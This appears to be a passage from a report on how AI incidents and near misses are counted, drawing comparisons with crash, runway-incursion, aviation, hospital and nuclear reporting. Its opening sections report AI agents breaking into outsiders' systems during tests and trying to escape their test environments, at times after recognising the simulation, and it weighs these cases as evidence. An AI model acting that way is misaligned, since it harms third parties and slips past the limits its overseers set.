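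Test failures are limited as an early warning because a low count may just mean that nobody has thought of the right test. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe in the models. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

Critics of these counts object first that the test conditions are artificial. Experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) traced the early cases to preventable weaknesses in test environments built by people. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, said the conditions in another case "do not reflect ordinary use". AISI itself warns that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Errors in its set-up had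 led agents in some runs to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits.

This is a good objection to using the 10 affected runs out of 122 as a forecast for the public, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the evidence. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also points out that companies give capable agents special access for internal research, where conditions may be closer to those in the tests than to those of a public chatbot. However, the newer models in Anthropic's simulation took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% to real systems, and the true figure could be much lower.

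A second objection is that the number of failures rises with the number of tests, even if the model stays the same. Mills makes this point about the tens of thousands of episodes, since companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In an adversarial experiment where leaving the test environment was the only way to solve the task, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts.

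Dividing by the number of runs removes this effect if the tests stay the same, but developers usually make them harder as models improve. A harder test can raise the failure rate of an unchanged model, so comparing models requires running them on one fixed test, as in Anthropic's simulation.

Counts of severe events seem less sensitive to search effort. Anthropic's wider search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as its first but found no incident that the company did not already know about, partly because the added transcripts were mostly low-risk. The counts still depend on how well the search tools work. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its three main incidents, some would have caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried the company most.

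The hardest objection to answer is that counting penalises developers that search for incidents. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Without the review, Anthropic's public total would have stayed at zero, the same as that of any developer that never searched its logs. Instead, the company got critical headlines around the world, and a security specialist quoted by Wired called the laboratories' conduct negligence. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal reporting duties begin when a company knows of an incident, and that finding out can be expensive, as the search showed. A company can therefore save money and keep its count low by not searching.

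The same incentive could affect outside testers, whose access depends on developers. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in September that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The report does not link the decision to AISI's disclosure a month earlier. But if developers started avoiding testers who publish failures, the resulting drop in published failures would look like progress.

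Companies should be required to search for failures, so that they can't lower their counts by not looking. They should also publish what they searched along with what they found. Readers could then distinguish a count of zero after a review of 481 million transcripts from a count of zero without a review, which means almost nothing. Independent checks would help too, and Anthropic has given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and staff. California's experience suggests that these measures won't make companies' counts comparable unless someone other than the companies defines a failure.

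### Separating failures by their effect on outsiders

Much of the argument concerns failures that stayed inside a test. When a model under test breaks into a stranger's system, the number of trials and the missing safeguards help to explain the event, but they don't make it less of an incident. The 2026 disclosures can be sorted on that basis:

| Effect on outsiders | Examples | Suitable count |
|---|---|---|
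| Harm occurred | Hugging Face; the four Anthropic incidents | AI incidents, with a note that they arose in testing |
| Action against outsiders, no harm found | The AISI case | Near misses |
| None | Opus 5.5's attempts to leave its test environment | Failures per run on a named test |

A harm-only total would then include the five cases in the first row and leave out AISI's 19 actions, however alarming they were. The third row would appear as a rate and never enter an incident total, so a company that ran more tests would get a more precise figure rather than a worse one.

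The tens of thousands of episodes can't yet be divided this way. If the total were 20,000 and 1% had harmed somebody, there would be 200 incidents; if the share were 0.1%, there would be 20. Both figures fit the statement that most episodes are not known to have caused harm. "Not known" also doesn't mean that investigators have ruled harm out. The companies whose systems Claude entered, for example, didn't know it had done so until Anthropic told them.

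## What happened to the numbers when regulators changed the rules

The AIID and AIM changed many of their rules gradually or without a public date, which makes the effects hard to measure. Regulators usually apply a new reporting rule from a fixed day, so anyone can compare the counts before and after, although other factors that affect the counts may change at the same time. Two American cases have usable figures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) narrowed its rule on reporting crashes of automated vehicles in June 2025, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) widened its definition of a runway incursion in October 2007.

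### The crash order and its amendments

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order requires named companies, currently 106, to report certain crashes on public roads. It covers self-driving systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, and "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash.

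NHTSA has amended the order three times. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) took effect six weeks after the original, too soon to leave an earlier series for comparison. The second amendment added data fields from 15 May 2023, according to NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions*. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed which crashes count, with effect from 16 June 2025:

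| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minor self-driving crashes | Any physical contact | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or the self-driving vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Driver-assistance crashes | Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, without tow-aways, and a vehicle must have struck the vulnerable road user |
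| Crashes that concern several companies | Each company reports | One company reports, unless another has different information |

The description of the old self-driving rule comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The old driver-assistance rule appears in NHTSA's *Summary Report Standing General Order ADAS L2* (2022). Serious self-driving crashes, including tow-away crashes, must still be reported regardless of who hit whom.

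NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary self-driving car, because minor collisions had seldom helped its investigators. It also declined to collect reports of near misses, citing the extra burden on companies.

### Self-driving crashes before and after June 2025

The number of reports would have fallen even if the number of crashes had stayed the same. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) reduced 2,295 rows in the old self-driving file to 1,520 incidents. Some crashes had several rows because companies had updated their reports, and others because two companies had each filed one, as Cruise and its owner, General Motors, often did. If the new rule had removed every duplicate, the same crashes would have produced a third fewer rows.

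Counts of separate crashes are more informative. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, a presentation for NHTSA, counted crashes of cars and other light vehicles up to June 2025:

| Year | Separate crashes |
|---|---|
| 2021, from July | 65 |
| 2022 | 148 |
| 2023 | 295 |
| 2024 | 495 |
| 2025, to June | 434 |

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, combined the old and new files. Jang then removed duplicates, parking-lot crashes and cases in which the system was off, which left 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and 1,622 from January 2025 to August 2026.

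Neither source gives monthly figures for before and after the change, but together they allow an estimate. For 2021 to 2024, Jang's stricter filters kept about 83 crashes for every 100 of Wiacek's. If that ratio also held in early 2025, about 360 of Jang's 1,622 crashes came before the new rule. Recorded crashes would then have risen by about a third, from roughly 65 a month before the change to 87 a month after it. They rose despite the narrower rule because robotaxi use was growing quickly.

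NHTSA expects 5,425 self-driving crash reports a year, over five times the annual pace in Jang's data. It made that forecast to estimate the cost of the paperwork, so the figure shouldn't be used in place of counts of actual reports.

The new rule could have removed many crashes from the count. In about 63% of the light-vehicle crashes in Wiacek's data, another vehicle had rear-ended, sideswiped or backed into the self-driving one. These are the crashes the $1,000 threshold can exclude, though many probably caused more damage than that.

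Severe crashes give a better idea of how many crashes the new rule excluded, because it still covers them. Jang reports that 103 of the 828 crashes before 2025 (12.4%) involved an airbag deployment or at least a suspected minor injury. By subtraction, so did 216 of the 1,622 since then (13.3%). If the new rule had excluded half of all crashes, all of them mild, the severe share among those still reported would have doubled. The small rise suggests that the rule excluded about 10% of crashes, though chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from zero to about 30%.

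This estimate assumes that the true mix of severe and mild crashes stayed the same and that the fields on the old and new forms mean the same thing. Neither assumption is certain. If crashes were becoming milder as the technology improved, the rule could have removed more than 10% without much change in the severe share.

### Crashes per mile across the change

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that self-driving crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But the rule changed during 2025, so the 1,021 crashes behind that year's rate were counted under the old rule for five and a half months and under the new one for six and a half. Any crashes that the new rule left out would make the fall look too large.

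The possible error in the rate is limited. At 9.4 crashes per million miles, the 187 million miles driven in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 crashes. For the true rate not to have fallen, the new rule would have had to exclude about 740 of them, or 56% of all crashes after mid-June. If it excluded 10% of crashes after mid-June, the corrected 2025 rate is about 5.8 per million miles. If it excluded 30%, the rate is about 6.8, well below 9.4.

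The rate also fell while the old rule was in force, so the rule change can't explain that decline. According to industry association figures cited in the framework, total self-driving mileage was about 44 million in mid-2023, 70 million a year later and 145 million by May 2025. If Wiacek's crashes were spread evenly within each year, there were about 15 per million miles in the first interval and between 8 and 9 in the second. These rates are rough because crashes were probably not spread evenly, and Cruise's suspension in October 2023 changed which companies were driving most of the miles.

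Later figures for a single company do not belong in this series. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates 4.8 to 6.3 crashes per million miles for Waymo in four metropolitan areas from June 2025 to April 2026. That is lower than the earlier rate for all companies, but the rule and the mix of companies are different, and the paper had to estimate the mileage.

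### Driver assistance and the interrupted time series

Tesla accounts for about 85% of the driver-assistance crashes reported under the order, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026). Its counts for January to June of each year were:

| 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 261 | 269 | 476 | 826 |

Tesla reported about 79 crashes a month in the first half of 2025, 95 a month in the second half and 138 a month in the first half of 2026. Electrek calls the half-year comparison "apples-to-apples", and it does avoid comparing part of a year with a full one. But the article still lists tow-aways among the reasons for reporting a driver-assistance crash, and a tow-away alone has not been enough since June 2025.

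A common way to estimate the effect of such a change is an interrupted time series. The analyst fits a trend to the counts from before the change, extends it, and compares it with what happened afterwards. In its simplest form,

Y(t) = a + b × t + c × D(t) + d × D(t) × (t − T)

Here *Y* is the count, *t* is time and *T* is the date of the change. *D* is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The earlier trend has a starting level *a* and a slope *b*. The coefficient *c* measures a sudden jump and *d* measures a change in the slope. A new counting rule should mainly cause a jump, whereas safer technology would usually change the trend gradually over months or years.

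Whether Tesla's crash count for the first half of 2026 was unusually high depends on the growth rate used for comparison. Steady percentage growth fitted to the four counts from 2022 to 2025 predicts about 580 crashes, and the actual count was 42% higher. If the 77% growth from 2024 to 2025 had continued, there would have been about 842 crashes, and the actual count was 2% lower. With only four earlier counts, one of them well above the others, this method can't establish whether the 2026 count departed from the earlier trend or continued it.

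Dropping tow-aways could only have lowered the count, so the new rule did not cause the 42% excess. A likely reason is that people drove more with the system on, since Tesla has sold more cars and more subscriptions to its Full Self-Driving software. Electrek could not calculate a crash rate because Tesla does not publish mileage for these systems that others can check.

Late reporting is another possible cause of jumps. In August 2025 NHTSA was investigating Tesla for reporting crashes months after they happened, sometimes in one large batch, according to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla over handling of Autopilot and FSD*. Such a batch creates a spike in a chart by filing date but is spread over earlier months in a chart by crash date. Counts for recent months also start out too low. Tesla's count for May 2026 rose by 139, from 68, when Electrek added the newest data.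 The June count was probably still incomplete when Electrek published its comparison.

The counts also depend on which crashes companies know about. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month. A carmaker that starts receiving automatic crash data from its vehicles will report more crashes even if the rule and the number of crashes stay the same.

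### Runway incursions in October 2007

On 1 October 2007, the FAA widened its definition of a runway incursion. It had previously counted an incursion only if an aircraft was in potential conflict with whatever was on the runway. An aircraft that crossed an empty runway without permission was a "surface incident", according to Shackelford's *FAA to use ICAO definition of runway incursion*. The FAA's new definition was the international one, which covers any "incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle, or person" on the protected area of a runway. AIN's *Washington report new runway incursion rules* (2007) notes that countries had used at least 20 different definitions before the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted this one in 2005.

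The US Department of Transportation expected the new definition to triple the total number of runway incursions. The FAA (2008) reported an average of 5.5 incursions per million flight operations from 2004 to 2007, so tripling would raise the rate to about 16.5 even if nothing changed on the runways. The department also said the new definition explained a spike from October 2007 in Category C incursions, a less serious class.

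The definitions of the two most serious categories did not change. Category A covers narrowly avoided collisions, and Category B covers events with a significant potential for collision. Their combined total shows no jump when the new rule began:

| US fiscal year | Definition of an incursion | Serious incursions (A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 53 |
| 2006 | Old | 31 |
| 2007 | Old | 24 |
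| 2008 | New | 25 |
| 2009 | New | 12 |

*Runway incursions down by 50%* (Wood, 2009) gives the figures for 2008 and 2009. The fiscal year begins on 1 October, so each year in the table falls entirely under one definition. The difference between 24 and 25 is negligible. Anyone who saw only the expected tripling of the total might have concluded that runways had suddenly become much more dangerous.

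Serious incursions are so rare that chance can also make the counts misleading. There were 10 in the first three months under the new definition, compared with two in the same months a year earlier. But there were fewer in the rest of the year than in the same months of 2007, and the annual total barely changed. Even a difference as large as the 2009 drop from 25 to 12 would occur by chance alone about one time in twenty.

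Traffic also affects the comparison. With two weeks of fiscal year 2008 left, the GAO (2008), the auditing office of the US Congress, reported 23 serious incursions, one fewer than in 2007. But the rate per million take-offs and landings had risen because there were fewer flights.

### Ways to repair a broken series

The most direct remedy is to count under both rules for a while. If the old rule gives 100 events during the overlap and the new one gives 80, an analyst can multiply earlier counts by 0.8 to make them comparable with later ones. This assumes the new rule would always have excluded 20% of events, which is doubtful for self-driving cars. In Wiacek's data, 5% of the crashes in 2021 involved a car without a safety driver, compared with 89% in 2025. The types of crash also changed, so the share of minor collisions may have changed too.

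The FAA could count incidents under both the old and new rules because it had always tracked surface incidents and continued to do so. It only had to add them to the old total or subtract them from the new one. NHTSA's new order replaced the old one in a single day, so there was no period of reporting under both. California's crash reports may partly fill that gap, because the state's collision form, like the old federal rule, covered any physical contact. Where a company had to report crashes to both the state and NHTSA after June 2025, researchers could match the two sets of reports to see which crashes the federal rule leaves out.

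Another remedy is to apply one rule to old and new records. This works when the old rule was broader, because researchers can discard extra events but can't recover events that nobody recorded. The IIHS (2026) started with separate records from NHTSA's files and excluded 25% because they took place off public roads, involved manual driving or were not crashes. It judged 78% of the rest to be milder than the crashes that people normally report to the police. That left only 16 or 17 of every 100 records comparable with police data on human drivers.

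Waymo publishes its own series of crash counts. In September 2025, it combined the old and new federal files and published notes on how it had handled the change (Waymo, 2025). Readers can check those decisions, but Waymo still chooses how to count its own crashes.

Recoding also adds errors. Jang used a language model to classify, from companies' written accounts, whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. On records selected to match the IIHS's, the model marked 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. When Jang edited the accounts in ways that should have made no difference, the model's answer changed about 18% of the time. In 17.9% of crashes with an airbag deployment, the account did not mention the airbag and the model classified the crash as not reportable. This kind of recoding is nearly impossible for Tesla's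 crashes because the company has withheld 99.9% of its accounts as confidential.

The remaining remedy is to track a group of severe events whose definition stayed the same, as with the two top runway categories. Analysts need to check that the group really measures severity. For self-driving cars, tow-aways are reportable under both rules, but they can mislead because robotaxi companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In Jang's data, when all tow-aways are counted along with injuries and airbag deployments, the severe share rises from 29% before 2025 to 50% afterwards. If only tows of the other vehicle count, it rises from 14% to 16%. Most of the larger increase therefore came from companies collecting their own cars, rather than from crashes becoming more serious.

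Changes in how crashes are sorted can also move severe crashes between series. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's charts used to classify a crash as self-driving if the vehicle was equipped with a self-driving system, but now classify it by the system in use. Reports that don't identify the system go into a separate file, so someone who downloads only the self-driving and driver-assistance files will miss them. The IIHS has asked NHTSA to mark whether each crash met the criteria for serious crashes or only those for minor ones, which would make it easier to track a consistent group of severe crashes over time.

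NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which could change the rule again. The agency kept the 30-second window in 2026 partly because a different one would make trends harder to compare. If the rule does change, having companies report under both the old and new versions for a time would keep later counts comparable with earlier ones and would add little work. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours, so 100 extra reports a month for three months would take 600 hours, about 3% of the 19,208 hours it expects the order to require each year.

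## Whether near misses predict harm

NHTSA chose not to collect reports of near misses because of the burden on companies, but aviation has collected them for 50 years. Near misses are worth counting mainly because serious harm is often too rare to learn from quickly. If a type of accident happens once in five years, it could take decades to find out whether a safety measure works, whereas near misses of the same type might happen every week. This reasoning assumes that near misses and harm share causes. Forecasting harm from the count also requires knowing how often such situations end in harm.

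### Heinrich's triangle

Many versions of the argument that near misses predict harm go back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, Heinrich concluded in 1931, after working with around 1,500 organisations, that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

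Heinrich's 300 accidents were unintended events that damaged plant, equipment or materials without hurting anyone, so they were not near misses as AI databases use the term. Later versions of the triangle add near misses as an even larger layer at the bottom. Heinrich also applied the ratio to accidents of the same kind, a condition people often leave out when they quote the ratio.

*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) separates the theory's claim that minor events outnumber serious ones in the shape of a triangle from its claim that both have similar causes. The first can be true without the second. Suppose a warehouse has 280 slips and 20 dropped loads a year. If one in 2,800 slips and one in 20 dropped loads cause a serious injury, the warehouse can expect 1.1 serious injuries a year. A new floor that prevents every slip would reduce accidents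 by 93% but expected serious injuries by only 9%, to 1.0.

The 2018 study tested the first claim on more than 25,000 American mining workplaces over 13 years. Workplaces with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death later, although the shape of the triangle depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity. This is good evidence that minor incidents help identify dangerous workplaces, but weaker evidence that minor incidents and deaths have the same causes, because a badly run mine may have more accidents of every kind for different reasons.

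An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 shows how the second claim can mislead. It killed 15 people after workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its refinery processes were safe. Preventing slips and cuts does little to stop a tower from overflowing. A list of workers' mistakes is also unlikely to reveal a faulty design, and critics quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* object that Heinrich's approach focuses on workers' behaviour and neglects the system around them.

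### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop near Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning anyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

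The two flights clearly shared a cause, so the case supports sharing reports of near misses. But it doesn't show how often near misses lead to harm, because investigators found this one by working backwards from a crash, and that method can't show how many similar near misses had no crash after them.

In 1975 the FAA set up its own reporting programme, which received no reports in six months, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The airline pilots' union objected to sending reports to the agency that could punish its members. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, agreed to run a replacement, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

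The system protects people who report in two ways, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes. First, NASA removes identifying details and destroys the original reports. Second, the FAA offers limited immunity. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
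- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot reported the event to NASA within 10 days of it, or of when they should have known about it.

These conditions affect which events pilots report to NASA. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a strong reason to report it, whereas one who notices a faded taxiway marking gains nothing by reporting it. The mix of reports therefore depends partly on which mistakes the FAA might punish.

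The number of reports NASA receives can rise or fall without a matching change in the danger of a flight. Reports grew 22-fold, from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, while airline travel became much safer. They fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that the agency does not verify reports. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* cites NASA as saying that it is difficult to infer how common a problem is from voluntary reports, partly because some people in aviation do not know about the reporting system. The New York Times found that near misses in the database had more than doubled in a decade. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes the newspaper as saying it was unclear whether safety had worsened or reporting had increased.

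NASA also tried to measure the frequency of safety events directly, by surveying pilots. The National Academies reviewed the project and recommended against using its public data to estimate rates or trends, because the survey was flawed. Surveys can avoid some of the bias in voluntary reports, but only if they are done well.

Some types of aviation event have nearly complete records. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Better reporting alone could therefore raise the count by at most about 10%, so a much larger rise would mean that collisions had increased. At least 10 systems besides the main one contribute to this record.

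ASRS is useful mainly for what people learn from individual reports. After one alert, staff at Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA says the reports also had considerable influence on the 1981 rule against non-essential cockpit activity at critical times. It calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

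### Hospitals that report more

Hospitals collect reports of harm and near misses, often in the same system. In one study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% major harm, which works out to between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one. Another estimate they cite puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. The two figures measure different things, since staff report only some near misses. A forecaster who applied a hospital ratio to AI could therefore choose almost any number between 4 and 300.

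A hospital may have many incident reports because it is dangerous or because its staff are unusually willing to speak up. *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting and Relationship to Safety and Quality Data in Acute Hospitals* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) tested this in England, where hospitals send reports to a national system. Hospitals with higher reporting rates scored better on safety culture in staff surveys and had better ratings for managing risk, but the study found no link between reporting rates and death rates adjusted for the mix of patients. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) examined almost six million English reports and also found no significant link with mortality.

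These studies are good evidence against ranking hospitals by their number of reports, but weaker evidence on whether high-reporting hospitals are safer. The staff surveys asked about incident reporting as well as wider safety culture, so some of the first correlation is close to circular. Death rates are also an insensitive measure of safety, because most hospital deaths are unrelated to safety incidents. A hospital could prevent many falls and medication errors without noticeably changing its death rate.

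### Giving each event a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how close each reported event came to disaster. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in 1979, shortly after part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open in that accident, and the programme's list of earlier events includes a similar failure at the Davis-Besse plant 18 months before.

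The programme starts with reports that plant operators must file by law. The NRC also has inspectors at every plant, and Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes compliance as "virtually absolute". Operators filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Initial screening removed 141. Further analysis of the other 24, together with a failure that inspectors identified separately, produced 10 precursors.

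The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the calculation. Analysts enter the event into a model of the plant, mark the equipment that failed or was unavailable, and calculate the probability that everything else needed for core damage would have gone wrong. If equipment was broken while the reactor ran normally, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the time it lasted. An event generally qualifies as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, though some plants have a higher threshold for events such as an emergency shutdown.

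Suppose a plant loses outside power. It has two emergency generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the operators have a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time. If these failures are independent, the probability of core damage is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 200,000

If one generator is already out for repair, the probability is 1/100 × 1/20, or 1 in 2,000. Each case adds one power loss to a simple count, although the second is 100 times as dangerous.

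Real events vary even more. When a South Texas reactor lost outside power in July 2024 and its emergency equipment started, the NRC put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million. Its estimate for a 1996 power loss at the Catawba plant, where an emergency generator was out for maintenance, was 2 in 1,000, or 500 times as high. Changes in the models may explain some of that difference.

The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them carried about 65% of the total risk, so the total risk can change greatly while the count stays almost the same.

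Counts and risk can also move in opposite directions. Sattison reports 169 precursors for 1969–1979, or about 15 a year, and 58 for 1980–1981, or 29 a year. The yearly count rose partly because more reactors were running, but the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell from 2.3 to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years because the later events were less dangerous.

The programme still has a counting rule, and changes to it can distort trends. In 1987 it began to include in its main results only events with a probability above one in a million. Sattison's figures show what this did:

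| Rule | 1985 | 1987 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selected events | 63 | 63 | None |
| Only those above one in a million | 40 | 33 | −18% |
| All in 1985, only those above one in a million in 1987 | 63 | 33 | −48% |

The unit of counting matters here too. A faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant became two precursors in 2024 because it affected two reactors.

The models and screening have changed many times. The NRC believes its early screening missed some precursors from the 1970s and 1980s, and that its simpler early calculations may have overstated the risk of some events. Since 2018 it has also included earthquakes when it assesses broken equipment. Sattison therefore considered the reports unsuitable for judging overall risk trends. The NRC is more positive because the most dangerous precursors have also become rarer. But it says the data should be only one input into a judgement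 about safety.

### What happens when the rule widens

The NRC's method suggests a simple way to forecast harm from near misses. Multiply the number of events of each kind by the chance that such an event causes harm, then add the results:

H = Σᵢ nᵢ × qᵢ

Here *H* is the expected number of harms, *n* is the number of events of kind *i*, and *q* is the chance that each one causes harm. Suppose a database records 400 near misses a year, each with a 1 in 200 chance of harm. Another year of similar events should produce two harms on average, though there is about a 14% chance of none.

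The database then widens its rule to admit 4,000 milder events a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm:

| Events counted | Number | Chance of harm from each | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original near misses | 400 | 1 in 200 | 2 |
| Milder events | 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 |
| Both, with the correct chances | 4,400 | About 1 in 1,800 on average | 2.4 |
| Both, with the old ratio | 4,400 | 1 in 200 | 22 |

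Applying the old ratio to the new total makes the forecast about nine times too high. The risk has not increased, because the milder events were already happening before the rule changed. The true expectation was 2.4 before the change too, but the earlier estimate left out 0.4.

The wider count is also a poor measure of danger from then on. If the milder events increase by half, the total rises by 45% but expected harm rises by only 8%, to 2.6. If the original near misses double and the milder events stay level, the total rises by 9% but expected harm rises by 83%, to 4.4. A reader who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that danger rose more in the first case. The FAA's wider definition of a runway incursion has the same weakness.

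Keeping the two kinds of event separate solves that problem, but someone still has to estimate the chance of harm from each kind. This is hard for mild events. Even if none of the 4,000 caused harm, the data would be consistent with a chance as high as about 1 in 1,300 per event, or three harms a year. The NRC can estimate much smaller probabilities because it has models of each plant and long records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, but AI databases have no comparable models or records.

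The estimate also needs a correction for unrecorded events. If the database records only half of the near misses, expected harm is twice the estimate, provided the missing events are as dangerous as the recorded ones. They may well be milder, since dramatic events attract more reports.

### Near misses as reassurance

Even an accurate record of near misses can leave people feeling too safe. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

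In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants whether to risk driving a simulated Mars rover through a storm. Everyone received the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took more risks, although the near misses had not changed the stated chance of failure.

Surviving many near misses can be evidence of safety when nobody knows the risk beforehand, but it takes a lot of them. If each near miss has a 1 in 200 chance of causing harm, 50 in a row will pass harmlessly 78% of the time, so a harmless run of 50 is very weak evidence of a lower risk. A harmless run of 1,000 would happen less than 1% of the time at that risk, so it would be a good reason to think the true risk was lower.

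The way a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. An AI incident database could prompt either reaction to the same intercepted scam. "No money lost" is accurate but reassuring, while "a bank clerk stopped the transfer" shows how much depended on one person.

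### Which lessons fit AI

Wei and Heim looked for lessons for AI in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In these industries, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. They found that few systems both help people learn and hold companies responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages people from admitting mistakes. They suggest that governments and industry bodies consider letting employees, users and outsiders report AI near misses, without punishing those who report their own.

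Clear definitions matter for compliance as well as for statistics. Wei and Heim cite research on American states that exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Wei and Heim doubt that the AI industry can simply copy ASRS. A similar system for American railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those later withdrew. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their industry also has almost no unions, whereas unions help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Richards and colleagues point out that AI incident databases lack the specialist investigators that aviation has. Without investigators, even a database of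 thousands of near misses may offer no sound way to assign each one a probability.

Most of these lessons concern how to learn from reports, and following them would make the counts harder to interpret at first. If AI companies protected employees who reported near misses, reports would probably surge, as they did in aviation. To use the counts as forecasts, AI would need to meet four further conditions:

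| Condition | Nuclear plants | Robotaxis | Chatbots and AI agents | Fraud using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system stays much the same | Mostly | Partly, as software changes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Exposure is known | Yes, in reactor-years | Roughly, in miles | Mainly to companies | No |
| Near misses and harm share causes | Yes, for modelled accidents | Probably, for similar traffic conflicts | For some failures | For some methods |
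| No adversary adapts | Yes, as the programme excludes security events | Mostly | Often not | No |

A reactor may run for decades with the same basic design, but an AI company can replace a model within months. The earlier estimate of harmful chatbot conversations assumed that 60% of the relevant responses were undesirable in July 2025 and 8% by October. A forecaster who still used July's rate in October would have predicted more than seven times as much harm as one who used October's.

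Exposure matters because a forecast concerns future use. If 400 near misses came from one million robot-hours and a company plans two million next year, a reasonable starting estimate is 800 near misses and four harms. Without the hours, the forecaster has to assume that use will stay level, which is unlikely for most AI products.

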